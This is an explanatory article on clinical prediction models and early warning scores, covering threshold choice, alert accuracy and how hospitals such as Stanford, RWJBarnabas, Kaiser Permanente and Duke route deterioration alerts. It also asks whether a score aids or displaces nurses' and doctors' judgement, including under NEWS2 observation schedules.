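# Clinical prediction models: telling a decision aid from a replacement for clinical judgement

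## What a clinical prediction model produces and how it reaches the patient

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained model that estimates a patient's chance of a stated outcome from recorded data. The outcome may be a disease the patient already has, such as cancer in an ovarian tumour, or a future event, such as a cardiac arrest on the ward. Research on these models has grown quickly. Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, found 1,918 articles on the subject in PubMed for 2002 and 26,326 for 2022.

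Suppose two hospitals run the same model to predict which ward patients will get worse. In one, the score appears in the chart next to the blood pressure, and a nurse or doctor may look at it or not. In the other, a score above a fixed level automatically pages a critical-care team, who come to the bedside whether or not anyone on the ward thinks the patient is ill. The hospitals differ in whether the ward staff's judgement can still change what happens, and nobody could find that out by studying the model alone.

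### A probability is not yet a decision

A clinical prediction model uses predictors such as age, laboratory results and vital signs to calculate a number. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, describe this number as a continuous risk between 0 and 1. If the model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 women with a predicted cancer risk of 30% will turn out to have cancer, but whether to operate on any of them is a separate decision.

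Someone has to choose a threshold, the score that triggers an action, and Wynants and colleagues argue that this threshold is not part of the model. Their example is ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They express harm as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness: 95 for an undetected cancer, 15 for a cancer found and treated, and 5 for surgery on a benign tumour. Finding a cancer thus reduces harm by 80 points, while a needless operation adds 5. For a patient with risk p, the expected benefit of operating exceeds the expected harm when 80p is larger than 5(1 − p), which happens when p is above 5/85, or about 6%. An analyst who chose the threshold with the fewest wrong classifications would have picked 31%, and would have treated a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad, perhaps without realising it. In their data, ADNEX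 flags 98% of cancers at the 6% threshold and 88% at 31%.

Acting on a predicted risk also takes effort from staff. Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, describe two studies at a Dutch hospital of a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. In the first study, they randomised 79 anaesthesia physicians, who together treated over 12,000 patients. One group saw each patient's predicted risk on screen, without treatment advice. These physicians gave more preventive drugs, but their patients had no less nausea and vomiting. In the second study, the researchers added a treatment recommendation to the predicted risk and compared the periods before and after. Both prescribing and patients' outcomes improved.

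The second result is weaker evidence because it comes from a before-after comparison, and 34 of the 42 attending physicians had taken part in the earlier trial and received its results. But physicians also reported in interviews and a survey that a bare percentage took mental effort to use, which makes the finding easier to believe. Kappen and colleagues call the bare number an assistive format and the number with a recommendation a directive one, though the physician chose the drugs under both.

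### One score, from the bedside to the record

*Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* (Na, Ko and colleagues, 2021) describes a working version of the automatic page at Samsung Medical Center, a 1,989-bed hospital in Seoul, in enough detail to trace a single score from start to finish. An early warning score, often computed from vital signs, is meant to show that a hospital patient is getting worse. The hospital's score is a simple points total, not a probability.

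1. **Data.** A nurse enters blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness.
2. **Score.** The record system adds up the points.
3. **Threshold.** Something happens at 7 points or more.
4. **Recipient.** A text message goes to the rapid response team, the critical-care staff who come to ward patients who may be deteriorating.
5. **Triggered action.** The message itself activates the team, which should arrive within 10 minutes and finish its assessment within 30.
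6. **Clinician's response.** The team gives fluids or drugs, moves the patient to intensive care, or only offers advice.
7. **Record.** A team member logs what set off the call, when, and what the team did.

The ward's own nurses and doctors see a colour in the patient list, red for 7 and above, but do not get the alert. So this hospital displays the score to some of its staff and uses it to call others urgently.

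A model's integration is everything that connects its score to care, and each part can be designed differently. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes examples from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The hospital records both when a vital sign was measured and when it was entered into the record, and a live model can use only what has already been entered. When a prediction isn't urgent, the hospital prefers to email a person who coordinates the response. In one project, pharmacists learn which inpatients are likely to vomit. Before staff see any output, the model runs in silent mode, making predictions for current patients without sending them to anyone on the ward.

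If an alert leads to treatment that works, the patient does not deteriorate, and the correct warning is recorded as a false alarm. Yan and colleagues call this an open research problem.

### What one alert is worth

Take 1,000 patients, 20 of whom will deteriorate. Sensitivity is the share of those 20 whom the alert catches. Specificity is the share of the other 980 whom it leaves alone. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the patients divide like this:

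| | Will deteriorate | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alerts are correct, or about 14%. This share is called the positive predictive value. It is low because the patients who will stay well outnumber the others 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging a tenth of them produces 98 false alerts. If 200 of the 1,000 patients were going to deteriorate, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 160 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so two in three would be correct.

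*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. Patients deteriorated, meaning they died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care, in 4.6% of stays. At a moderate threshold, 6.3% to 17.3% of positive readings were followed by deterioration within 24 hours, depending on the score. At a higher threshold, the range was 14.5% to 23.3%. The National Early Warning Score at its moderate threshold flagged 115,301 stays, and patients deteriorated in 14,055 of them, about one in eight.

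Suppose a rule requires nurses to act on every alert in the example. If a bedside check takes 15 minutes (an invented figure), the 114 alerts take 28.5 hours, of which 24.5 are spent on patients who would not have deteriorated. If nurses can choose which alerts to act on, their judgement serves as a second test. If they correctly dismiss half of the false alerts and keep all the true ones, 16 of the remaining 65 checks, about a quarter, are for patients who are deteriorating. If they also dismiss two of those 16 patients, they save more than 12 hours but leave two people without help. Whether the rule is good depends on how well the nurses can tell these patients apart, which the model's sensitivity and specificity don't measure. Under either policy, someone still has to use judgement to identify the four sick patients who had no alert.

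The clinical teams in Toronto use this sort of table to choose thresholds. In a hypothetical project that Yan and colleagues present, one threshold gives about 7 alerts a month, of which 54% are correct, but catches only 19% of the patients the model is meant to find. Another gives about 49 alerts a month, of which 31% are correct, and catches 75% of those patients. If each alert leads straight to a consultation with a scarce specialist, the team may prefer the first threshold. The second is workable if the patient's own doctors first decide whether a consultation makes sense, though those doctors then have to sort through the alerts.

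### Decision aid and displacement

A model is used as a decision aid when its output is one consideration among others and the care given still varies with the clinician's own judgement. Displacement occurs when care follows the output whatever the clinician judges, even if a clinician formally signs off. The test is whether the patient would have received different care, given the same score, if the clinician had held a different opinion.

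Whether a model aids or replaces clinical judgement has to be asked separately for each decision. In Seoul, the team comes at 7 points whatever the ward staff think, so the score has replaced their judgement about whether to call. The score does not determine the treatment. After the hospital automated the call, the team provided nothing beyond advice for 37.5% of the high-scoring patients it saw.

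A score can also displace judgement in one direction only. At the two Brisbane hospitals where Blythe and colleagues interviewed 15 nurses and doctors, a nurse may call for emergency help at any score but may not do less than the score requires. One junior doctor described patients whose systolic blood pressure is normally 95. When it falls to 89, just below an alert limit of 90, the nurse has to wake the doctor, though both know that the patient is fine. Several nurses had also seen colleagues suspect that a patient was deteriorating but do nothing because the score had not reached the threshold, even though no rule stopped them from acting. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do show that a score can displace judgement through habit.

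The philosophy paper *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) draws a distinction close to these definitions. A person can treat an AI output as a contributory reason, which they weigh along with their own reasons, or as a pre-emptive reason, which replaces their own. Lange's subject is belief, though, and the care a clinician gives can differ from what they believe. A nurse may think a score is plainly wrong and still have to make the call it requires.

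Three things that people might take as signs of a decision aid turn out to settle very little. One is the product's label. Bezemer and colleagues (2019), in *A Human(e) Factor in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, put under the single heading of decision support both a displayed early warning score and an implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart without asking anyone. (Regulators have narrower definitions.)

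Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model aids or replaces clinical judgement, because the same software can be used in either way. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies, several of which used the same software version, Transpara 1.7.0. In Córdoba, the software only displayed its marks and scores, and the two radiologists who read every image made the decision. In a Swedish trial, the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read the image. In a Danish simulation, low scores counted as normal and the very highest led to automatic recall, so a large share of the images were classified without a radiologist's opinion.

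A person's signature on a decision shows only that they agreed to it. In the same Swedish trial, women in the top 1% of risk scores were recalled for further tests unless the radiologist saw an obvious false positive. A radiologist approved each of those recalls, but recall was the default, and doubting the score was not enough to change it.

### Replace, filter or assist

*Modelling the Impact of AI Systems for Clinical Decision Support* (Neves and Marsh, 2021) divides diagnostic uses into three types. A model may replace the clinician for all patients, filter patients so that the clinician sees fewer, or assist a clinician who still sees everyone. The Danish simulation is a filter and the Córdoba arrangement is assistance. The Swedish trial fits neither category well, because a radiologist read every image but the software determined how many radiologists read each one.

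Neves and Marsh then calculated the value of each use, assuming that 30% of the population had the disease. They invented the values: 5,000 units for a disease found, minus 500 for one missed, minus 50 for a false alarm and minus 100 for a consultation. They paired one predictor with a more accurate clinician. At one setting of the predictor, letting it diagnose the patients it classed as diseased and leaving the others to the clinician gained 384 units. Assistance gained 188. Letting the predictor send home the patients it classed as healthy lost 18 units, and lost more at every other setting. Neves and Marsh had expected this filter to help, but it added the predictor's missed cases to the clinician's.

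The figure for assistance probably overstates the benefit. It assumes that a clinician who disagrees with the predictor corrects half of her own mistakes and never gives up a right answer, which leaves out automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion too readily or to miss what the system does not flag. The division into replacement, filtering and assistance also describes how a model is designed to be used, which does not determine its effect on clinical judgement. Replacement and filtering displace judgement for every patient whom no clinician sees, but an assisting model can also displace it if hospital policy dictates the response to each score.

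Displacing clinical judgement can be appropriate. A defibrillator would be useless if it waited for a cardiologist's opinion. Lange rejects a more general argument for displacement, that if a source reliably outperforms you, mixing your own reasons into its output will on average make you less accurate. He objects that an opaque system gives few signs of having overlooked something, so people assume it has already considered what they know. He still proposes deferring by default, except when the case is outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has evidence the system probably did not consider. That last exception must come up often on a ward, as with the patient in Brisbane whose blood pressure is always 95.

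Some evidence from Seoul favours the automatic call. Among patients scoring 7 or more whom the team saw, the median time from first abnormal sign to the call fell from 60 minutes to 34, and hospital deaths fell from 38.5% to 27.2%. After statistical adjustment, the odds of death were 27% lower. However, Na and colleagues compared different years, and the automatic call seems to have brought the team somewhat milder cases: the median score dropped from 8 to 7, and visits that ended in advice alone rose from 13.4% to 37.5%. Part of the fall in deaths may come from that change in patients. Even allowing generously for this, there is no sign in the figures that patients did better when someone on the ward had to make the call.

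## Who is alerted and what they must do

In Seoul, the automatic call goes to the rapid response team. Four American health systems route their deterioration scores in four different ways, although two of them use the same model, the Epic Deterioration Index. The index comes with Epic Systems' hospital record system, one of the most widely used in the United States. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* reports that hundreds of hospitals have adopted the index since 2017, and that the best score for triggering action is unclear. Each hospital therefore chooses its own threshold and decides whom to alert when a patient crosses it.

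### One index, two recipients

The index scores each patient from 0 to 100. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a logistic regression, a common statistical formula for estimating risk, that uses 31 measures from the record and runs every 15 minutes. It predicts whether the patient will have a rapid response call, be transferred to intensive care, have a cardiac arrest or die in hospital. Clinicians decide on calls and transfers, so the index partly predicts what staff will do.

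Stanford Hospital alerts staff when a patient's score reaches 65. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) explains the choice of threshold. The hospital compared scores with outcomes in 6,232 stays, counting only the calls and transfers that came 6 to 18 hours after a score, because a shorter warning would leave too little time for prevention. Such events occurred in 2.4% of stays. About 20% of patients who reached the threshold had an event, but the threshold caught only about 20% of the patients who had one.

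Doctors and nurses at Stanford see that the patient is at high risk and that one in five such patients will need the response team or intensive care, but they don't see the score. Holdsworth and colleagues feared that staff would take a higher score within the high-risk group to mean a higher risk, and the model was not accurate enough to support that.

The alert goes to the patient's nurse and physician at the same time. They are supposed to judge whether it is relevant and then hold a short huddle with the rest of the team. A checklist covers the likely cause of any deterioration, the patient's vital signs and resuscitation wishes, possible changes to the care plan, and what to do if the patient gets worse. No treatment or transfer follows automatically. Ron Li, the senior physician on the project, says in *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration* (Armitage, 2024) that the alert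 triggers "basically a conversation that otherwise may not have happened". A nurse who thinks the alert is wrong loses a few minutes, and the patient's care can stay the same.

Stanford did not randomise patients, so Gallo and colleagues compared patients on either side of the alert threshold of 65, a method called regression discontinuity. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is probably about as ill as one whose score peaks at 66, but staff receive an alert only for the patient at 66. The researchers took the highest score from each stay. For patients within 7 points of the threshold, they fitted one line to the rate of escalations below 65 and another to the rate above it. They counted rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests as escalations. The rate should normally rise smoothly with the score, so if it drops abruptly at 65, the alert is the most likely reason,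 and the size of the drop estimates its effect.

Of the 9,938 patients on the participating units, 963 had scores close enough to the threshold to be included in the analysis. Escalations dropped by 10.4 percentage points at the threshold score of 65 (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The same analysis of scores that staff had never seen showed no significant jump, which makes it less likely that something other than the alert changes at 65. The estimate is fragile because the interval includes zero if the window extends more than 9 points on either side of the threshold. The result also applies only to patients near the threshold, since someone scoring 85, for example, may look so ill that staff don't need an alert.

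Fewer escalations may not mean healthier patients. If the huddle leads to earlier treatment, fewer patients will need rescuing, but a nurse who has just discussed a patient with the doctor may also see less reason to call the response team, however the patient is doing. Deaths would be clearer evidence. They fell by an estimated 0.4 points, but the interval ran from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 5.6, which is too wide to show whether the alert saved lives.

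RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, uses the same index to sort patients into green, yellow and red. A red score, from about 60 upwards, sends a text message directly to the rapid response team's phones. Becker's Hospital Review, which interviewed the system's chief medical officer in 2024, reports that the planners chose to bypass the bedside nurse and the attending physician to spare them administrative work and avoid delays. The message gives the main reason for the alert. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software withholds the message if the patient is already receiving intensive care or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

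Thomas Nahass, an intensive care physician, led a study of this programme, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The study compared high-risk patients before and after the rollout and covered 23,132 patients in 11 hospitals. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that rapid response activations rose from 25.3% of these patients' stays to 37.5%, and deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. After adjustment for the patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

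A red score evidently does not guarantee a visit, since 62.5% of high-risk stays after the rollout still had no activation. The rules for holding back messages probably explain part of this, and the team may have handled some patients by reading the chart or phoning the ward. Pennic takes the steady rate of transfers as proof that earlier visits prevent them, but it could equally mean that many of the extra visits went to patients who would never have needed intensive care.

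Stanford counted a fall in rapid response calls as a success, while RWJBarnabas presents a rise as progress. Both views make sense, because Stanford hoped to prevent emergencies and RWJBarnabas wanted to bring the team to patients sooner, so nobody can rank the two programmes by the change in their number of calls.

The RWJBarnabas researchers attribute the fall in deaths to the combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic messages, not to the index alone. The figures support this. For every 100 high-risk stays there were about 12 more activations and 4.5 fewer deaths. If the extra activations had prevented all of those deaths, more than one in three would have saved a life, which is hard to believe. Even with the risk-adjusted figure, it would be about one in four. The messages may also have brought the team sooner to patients it would have seen anyway,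 and trained staff may have watched all their patients more closely.

### A nurse between the score and the ward

In a pilot of its Advance Alert Monitor at two hospitals, Kaiser Permanente Northern California showed ward clinicians the scores on a dashboard that refreshed every six hours. When it extended the programme to its other 19 hospitals, it removed the scores from the dashboards. Instead, nurses working remotely watch the scores for all 21 hospitals. When a patient's score crosses the threshold, one of these nurses reviews the chart and contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020, *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*).

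The model in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) is a logistic regression built from 649,418 hospital stays. Every hour, it estimates the chance that a patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. At the alert threshold of 8%, it identifies 49% of the patients who deteriorate and produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients. Kaiser Permanente reports more than 16,000 alerts a year, or about two a day at each hospital.

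The remote nurse decides whether someone needs to go to the patient. If so, the rapid response nurse must assess the patient, consult the physician and record the visit within three hours of the alert, according to *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Compliance has stayed above 90%, but that figure counts visits and notes and doesn't measure whether the visits changed anything. After the consultation, the physician may move the patient to intensive care, ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or both, but the score doesn't require either.

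The hospitals joined one after another between August 2016 and January 2019, so Escobar's team could compare those that had the programme with those still waiting for it. The comparison group also included patients from the year before the first hospital joined. Patients crossed the threshold in 43,949 stays, and staff received the alert in 15,487 of them. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the patients whose alerts reached staff had died, against 20.4% in the comparison group. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower (confidence interval 10% to 22%). The researchers estimated that the programme prevented about 520 deaths a year.

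In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on the rapid response team at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, estimates that about half of the alerts are false. He says hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, which pulls nurses away from patients already flagged as high risk. Kaiser replied that its tools are meant to support clinicians, that care teams still make the decisions, and that it tests the systems rigorously and monitors them continuously.

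Mitchell and the company can both be right, because they are talking about different decisions. In Modesto, someone has to check on a patient when the score triggers an alert, but nobody has to treat the patient because of it.

Mitchell's estimate of false alerts may even be low. In the comparison group, where nobody received an alert, 20.9% of the patients who crossed the threshold spent time in intensive care during their stay and 14.4% died in hospital, so at least about 65% did neither. Mitchell may be counting an alert as correct whenever the patient turned out to need attention, and the remote nurses presumably screen out some false alerts before he hears of them.

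Nurses might have had less time for patients who never triggered an alert, so Escobar's team also checked whether those patients had been harmed. Their risk of death was about the same with the programme as without it. Patients who did trigger an alert, the group Mitchell worries about, died less often overall with the programme. The death rates therefore don't show the diversion he describes, though it could still harm individual patients when a ward is short of nurses.

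Kaiser's arrangement oddly gives discretion to the remote nurse, who may drop an alert but has only the chart to go on, which is also where the model gets its data. The nurse who can see the patient can't skip the assessment. Mitchell points out that some patients look unwell before anything shows in their laboratory results or on the monitor. The reverse must also be true, yet a nurse who already knows that a patient looks fine still has to do the check. But a nurse who hasn't seen the patient recently can't know that without going to look.

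Duke Health also routes its alerts away from the ward's own nurses, after problems with an automated National Early Warning Score. The Duke Institute of Health Innovation, which develops the health system's models, reports that the score failed to reduce deaths or unplanned transfers to intensive care and left front-line nurses with alarm fatigue. Escobar cites an evaluation in which front-line nurses largely ignored an automated version of the same score.

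Duke's current model went live at Duke University Hospital in May 2025. It covers patients on intermediate and step-down units, who need closer monitoring than ordinary ward patients but not intensive care. Every 20 minutes it recalculates each patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours. If the risk is above the threshold, the software pages the charge nurse, who coordinates the shift for the hospital's Patient Response Team, and then sends no more pages about that patient for six hours. Duke lengthened this pause from four hours with the nurses' help. By mid-April 2026 the model had produced 3,966 pages for 1,437 stays, nearly three per stay, and the charge nurse was getting 8.7 a day.

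At Duke Raleigh Hospital, a rounding nurse reads the chart and then briefly assesses the patient at the bedside. If the patient is actively deteriorating, the nurse calls the rapid response team and confers with the attending physician. If there is only some cause for concern, the nurse tells the first-call physician and the bedside nurse. In both cases the patient stays on the rounding list for the next 24 hours.

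Duke Regional Hospital was still choosing its thresholds in April 2026. It planned to base them partly on how many patients its nurses have time to see. This is sensible, but two patients with the same predicted risk could then be treated differently at two Duke hospitals because one has more nurses. Duke had not yet published any results on patient outcomes.

### What the alert settles and what it leaves open

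The four programmes differ most in who receives the alert and how much that person may refuse.

| | Stanford | RWJBarnabas | Kaiser Permanente | Duke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Epic Deterioration Index | Epic Deterioration Index | Advance Alert Monitor | Duke's own machine-learning model |
| **Update** | Every 15 minutes | Every 15 minutes | Every hour | Every 20 minutes |
| **Threshold** | Score of 65 | Score of about 60 | 8% risk within 12 hours | Preset risk level; Duke Regional is choosing its own |
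| **Recipient** | The patient's nurse and physician | Rapid response team | Remote nurse, then rapid response nurse | Response-team charge nurse or rounding nurse |
| **Expected action** | Judge the alert and hold a huddle | Assess the patient | Review the chart; if passed on, assess the patient within three hours | Review the chart and make a brief bedside assessment |
| **What staff may decline** | Any change in care | Treatment and transfer, but ward staff cannot stop the message | The remote nurse may drop the alert; the physician may decline treatment or transfer | Calling the response team or a physician, if the nurse finds no cause for concern |
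| **Reported result** | Escalations down 10.4 points at the threshold; no clear change in deaths | Deaths down from 23.1% to 18.6% | Risk of death within 30 days down 16% | None yet |

All four arrangements influence who looks at a patient and how soon, but none dictates a diagnosis, a treatment or a transfer. At RWJBarnabas, activations rose by almost half while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. If the team had been sending patients to intensive care because of the score, transfers should have risen too, so these figures suggest that the team remained free to decide.

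If a ward nurse at Stanford is sure that a patient with a red score is fine, she can say so in the huddle, and the alert may lead to no further action. At RWJBarnabas, the message has already gone to the response team, so critical-care staff hear about the patient whatever she thinks. She can still give them her opinion when they arrive. As in Seoul, the score replaces the ward's judgement about whether to call the team, but the team still uses its own judgement about treatment.

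Under a formal guideline that RWJBarnabas wrote with its lawyers, AI tools augment physicians' assessments and do not replace them. That seems accurate for treatment, but it doesn't fit the decision to alert the team, which the software now makes for every patient whose score turns red, apart from programmed exceptions.

An unnecessary visit usually does little harm to the patient who receives it, but it keeps the nurse from checking someone else. A rule about who gets looked at first therefore also determines who waits, as does a score that sets how often nurses must take a patient's vital signs. Kaiser dealt with this by giving its rapid response nurses no regular patients of their own. It budgeted 4.2 full-time posts per hospital, enough for one nurse at every hour of the week. A hospital that copied the alerts without the posts would be taking those hours from other patients.

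About half of the patients who deteriorate at Kaiser, and about four in five at Stanford, never trigger an alert, so staff still have to find these patients without one. If ward staff come to rely on alerts, they may become less watchful for these patients. None of the published results measures whether that has happened.

### Does it help to bypass the ward?

Automatic routing at RWJBarnabas fairly clearly displaces a judgement, at least in the decision to call. It also seems to help patients, but this is less certain.

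Other changes at RWJBarnabas during the rollout could also have lowered mortality. *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a summary from the American Organization for Nursing Leadership, mentions a new sepsis alert and a new process for learning from patients' deaths. Becker's Hospital Review adds that the health system was still completing its move to Epic's records in 2024. Patients also seem to have been somewhat less ill after the rollout, since the odds of death fell by 24% based on the raw death rates but by 18% after adjustment. Seoul's results point in the same direction but have the same weaknesses.

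The most direct test of this kind of routing is a 2014 randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, in which a rapid response team received automated alerts. Gallo and colleagues say a recent review found no other trial that randomised individual patients. Escobar reports that patients whose alerts reached clinicians had shorter hospital stays but were no less likely to die or go to intensive care. The trial was far smaller than Kaiser's study, so it could have missed a modest effect on deaths. Even so, its result counts against the view that paging the team is enough to save lives.

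A larger, more encouraging randomised trial gives strong evidence that early warnings can help. The trial, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, tested a system based on nurses' documentation and covered 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. But because the trial only compared units with and without the system, it can't show whether a warning works better when staff are free to disregard it.

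Kaiser's study is the largest of the four programmes' evaluations. Its staggered start makes it more convincing than a before-and-after comparison, because a general improvement over time would also have reached the hospitals still waiting to start. The researchers adjusted for such trends too, but they randomised the order of only the first three hospitals and scheduled the other 16 around practical constraints. They found no clinically important differences in vital-sign measurements, treatments or resuscitation orders that might explain the lower mortality. Escobar accepts that a broad change in the hospitals' culture could have produced the result. The dedicated nurses could also have lowered mortality without a score to guide them.

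The Stanford study has the best method for isolating the effect of an alert, but the fewest patients. Its confidence interval for deaths includes a fall as large as the one at RWJBarnabas, so the two results don't contradict each other. They also don't show that a mandatory page works better than a conversation.

In the Yale New Haven data, Edelson and colleagues found that the hand-calculated National Early Warning Score outperformed the Epic index. A positive reading on the simpler score was at least 20% more likely, in relative terms, to be correct. At the high-risk threshold, the Epic index gave a median warning of one hour, compared with eight hours for the simpler score. An hour may be plenty for a team that comes at once, but it leaves little time for a huddle about prevention. If RWJBarnabas did save lives with this index, the people who responded probably deserve much of the credit,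 and the same response to a better score might save more.

None of these studies kept the model the same and varied who received its alerts. Stanford's original protocol came closest. Holdsworth and colleagues planned to alert physicians alone and then add nurses one unit at a time, to measure what the nurses contributed. Gallo's analysis instead compared patients on either side of the alert threshold, which estimates the effect of the whole intervention. To find out whether bypassing the ward helps, a hospital would have to page the response team directly for some patients and, for others with the same scores, page a ward nurse who could decide whether to call the team.

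## How scores set the timing of nurse visits

The alerts at Stanford, RWJBarnabas, Kaiser and Duke bring someone to a patient whose score has just crossed a threshold. An early warning score can also set the timing of routine nurse visits. In British hospitals, it determines the observation interval, which is the longest a nurse may wait before next checking a patient's vital signs. The score therefore affects every patient on the ward, including those nobody is worried about.

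### A points table for the whole country

The score in question is the National Early Warning Score, the hand-calculated one that did better than the Epic index in the Yale New Haven comparison. The Royal College of Physicians (2017) introduced it in 2012 and revised it five years later as NEWS2. A nurse measures breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. Each measurement earns 0 to 3 points according to how far it lies from the normal range, and a patient on extra oxygen gets 2 more. The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) then turns the total into a timetable:

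| NEWS2 score | Minimum frequency of checks | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Routine monitoring continues |
| 1–4 | Every 4 to 6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to check more often or call for help |
| 3 in a single measurement | Every hour | The patient's medical team reviews the patient |
| 5–6 | Every hour | A clinician or team trained in acute illness makes an urgent assessment |
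| 7 or more | Continuous monitoring | A team with critical-care skills makes an emergency assessment |

These are still the recommended intervals for NHS hospitals, according to *Remote Vital Sign Monitoring in Acutely Unwell Hospital at Home Patients*, a recent feasibility study.

NEWS2 is a points table, not a trained model. A working group started from the scores hospitals already used, adjusted the points using clinical opinion and data, and compared the result with 33 other scores on almost 200,000 sets of observations. The points stay the same until the college revises them, and anyone can add them up by hand.

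With a fixed table, a small change in one measurement can greatly change how often a nurse must visit. A patient who breathes 22 times a minute (2 points), has a temperature of 38.5°C (1 point) and has a pulse of 110 (1 point) scores 4, so a nurse must come every four to six hours. If the pulse is 111, it adds 2 points instead of 1. The total is then 5, and the nurse must come every hour, which raises the number of daily visits from between four and six to 24.

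The points have better evidence behind them than the intervals. The working group could test whether high scores preceded deaths. For the timetable, it took a minimum of one check every 12 hours from earlier national guidance, thought that many patients would need more frequent checks, and settled the rest by agreement. Hope, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of using data from electronic protocols in nursing performance management*, note that nobody knows the best frequency for measuring vital signs.

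The Royal College of Physicians calls the score "an aid to clinical decision making", and a competent clinician may set a longer or shorter interval for patients with low scores. In later guidance, the college also allows for patients whose doctors have already agreed a different threshold, and it asks for hourly checks only "initially" when a score of 5 or 6 is new. But, as at the Brisbane hospitals, a nurse can add a visit on her own authority and isn't supposed to drop one. Her concern always overrides the score when she wants more help for the patient, but if she thinks the score is too high, she must leave the decision to someone more senior.

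### What the table does to a ward's day

In a hypothetical ward of 28 patients, twelve score 0, eleven score 1 to 4, four score 5 or 6, and one scores 7 or more. The patient scoring 7 or more is on continuous monitoring, so the nurses' rounds have to cover the other 27.

| Score | Patients | Checks per patient per day | Checks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| 1–4 | 11 | 4 to 6 | 44 to 66 |
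| 5–6 | 4 | 24 | 96 |
| Total | 27 | | 164 to 186 |

Four patients, 15% of those on the rounds, receive between 52% and 59% of the checks. Tóth, Meytlis and colleagues (2020), in *Let Sleeping Patients Lie, avoiding unnecessary overnight vitals monitoring*, put the time for one set of measurements at roughly three minutes. At that rate, the four patients need nearly 5 hours of measuring a day, and the whole ward needs between 8 and 9.5 hours.

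If a fifth patient moves from 4 points to 5, nurses have to make 18 to 20 more checks a day, which takes about an hour. That may well be a good use of their time, but most patients in the Yale data who reached the score's moderate threshold didn't deteriorate, so in most of the hourly checks nurses will find the patient no worse.

### From guidance to a countdown

Hospitals turn the Royal College of Physicians' recommendations into rules. Under the policy of Norfolk and Norwich University Hospitals, patients "must" have a full set of observations at least every 12 hours, and a score of 1 or more triggers instructions that include more frequent checks. Staff enter the results in an electronic observation system. The college wants such systems to leave its scoring and thresholds unaltered, which keeps the score comparable between hospitals but means that a ward can't adjust the thresholds to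 its own patients.

Hope and colleagues studied a general hospital in the south of England where nurses enter vital signs on handheld devices. The device accepts only a full set of vital signs, then records the time, calculates the score and displays what the nurse should do. The interval until the next check ranges from 30 minutes for the highest scores to 12 hours for the lowest. A white clock appears beside the patient's name when less than a quarter of the interval remains. The clock turns amber when the check is due and red when it is overdue by 30% of the interval. Ward computers show the clocks for all patients at once.

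During the study, the hospital began using the time stamps to judge its wards. The target was to complete 80% of checks within 133% of the scheduled interval, so an hourly check counted as late after 80 minutes. Managers compared the wards and made ward leaders responsible for the figures.

The researchers interviewed 17 nurses and support workers in June 2016. Before the target, staff had treated the scheduled times for checks as advice. One interviewee had never woken a patient at night to take vital signs. Others let patients with dementia sleep if they had been hard to settle. Some skipped night checks on patients whom the hospital had moved to another specialty's ward to free a bed, because they considered these patients well enough to go home. The most common complaint was about patients with chronic lung disease, who score points for low oxygen, fast breathing and a fast pulse even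 on a good day. Nurses would ask a doctor to write in these patients' notes that hourly checks weren't necessary.

(NEWS2 has since dealt with part of this last problem. It has a second oxygen scale for patients whose lungs can't safely reach normal levels, on which a saturation of 88% to 92% earns no points. A clinician has to decide to use it, and the points for breathing, pulse and extra oxygen remain.)

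After the target came in, some nurses took measurements they thought pointless from patients who didn't want to be disturbed. The database had no place to record why a check was late, so a nurse who had spent the hour resuscitating one patient was recorded as having neglected another. One nurse called this "a little bit demoralising". Some staff found a setting on the device that stopped the red clock, and they used it when they were sure a patient was stable, so that the check no longer showed as overdue.

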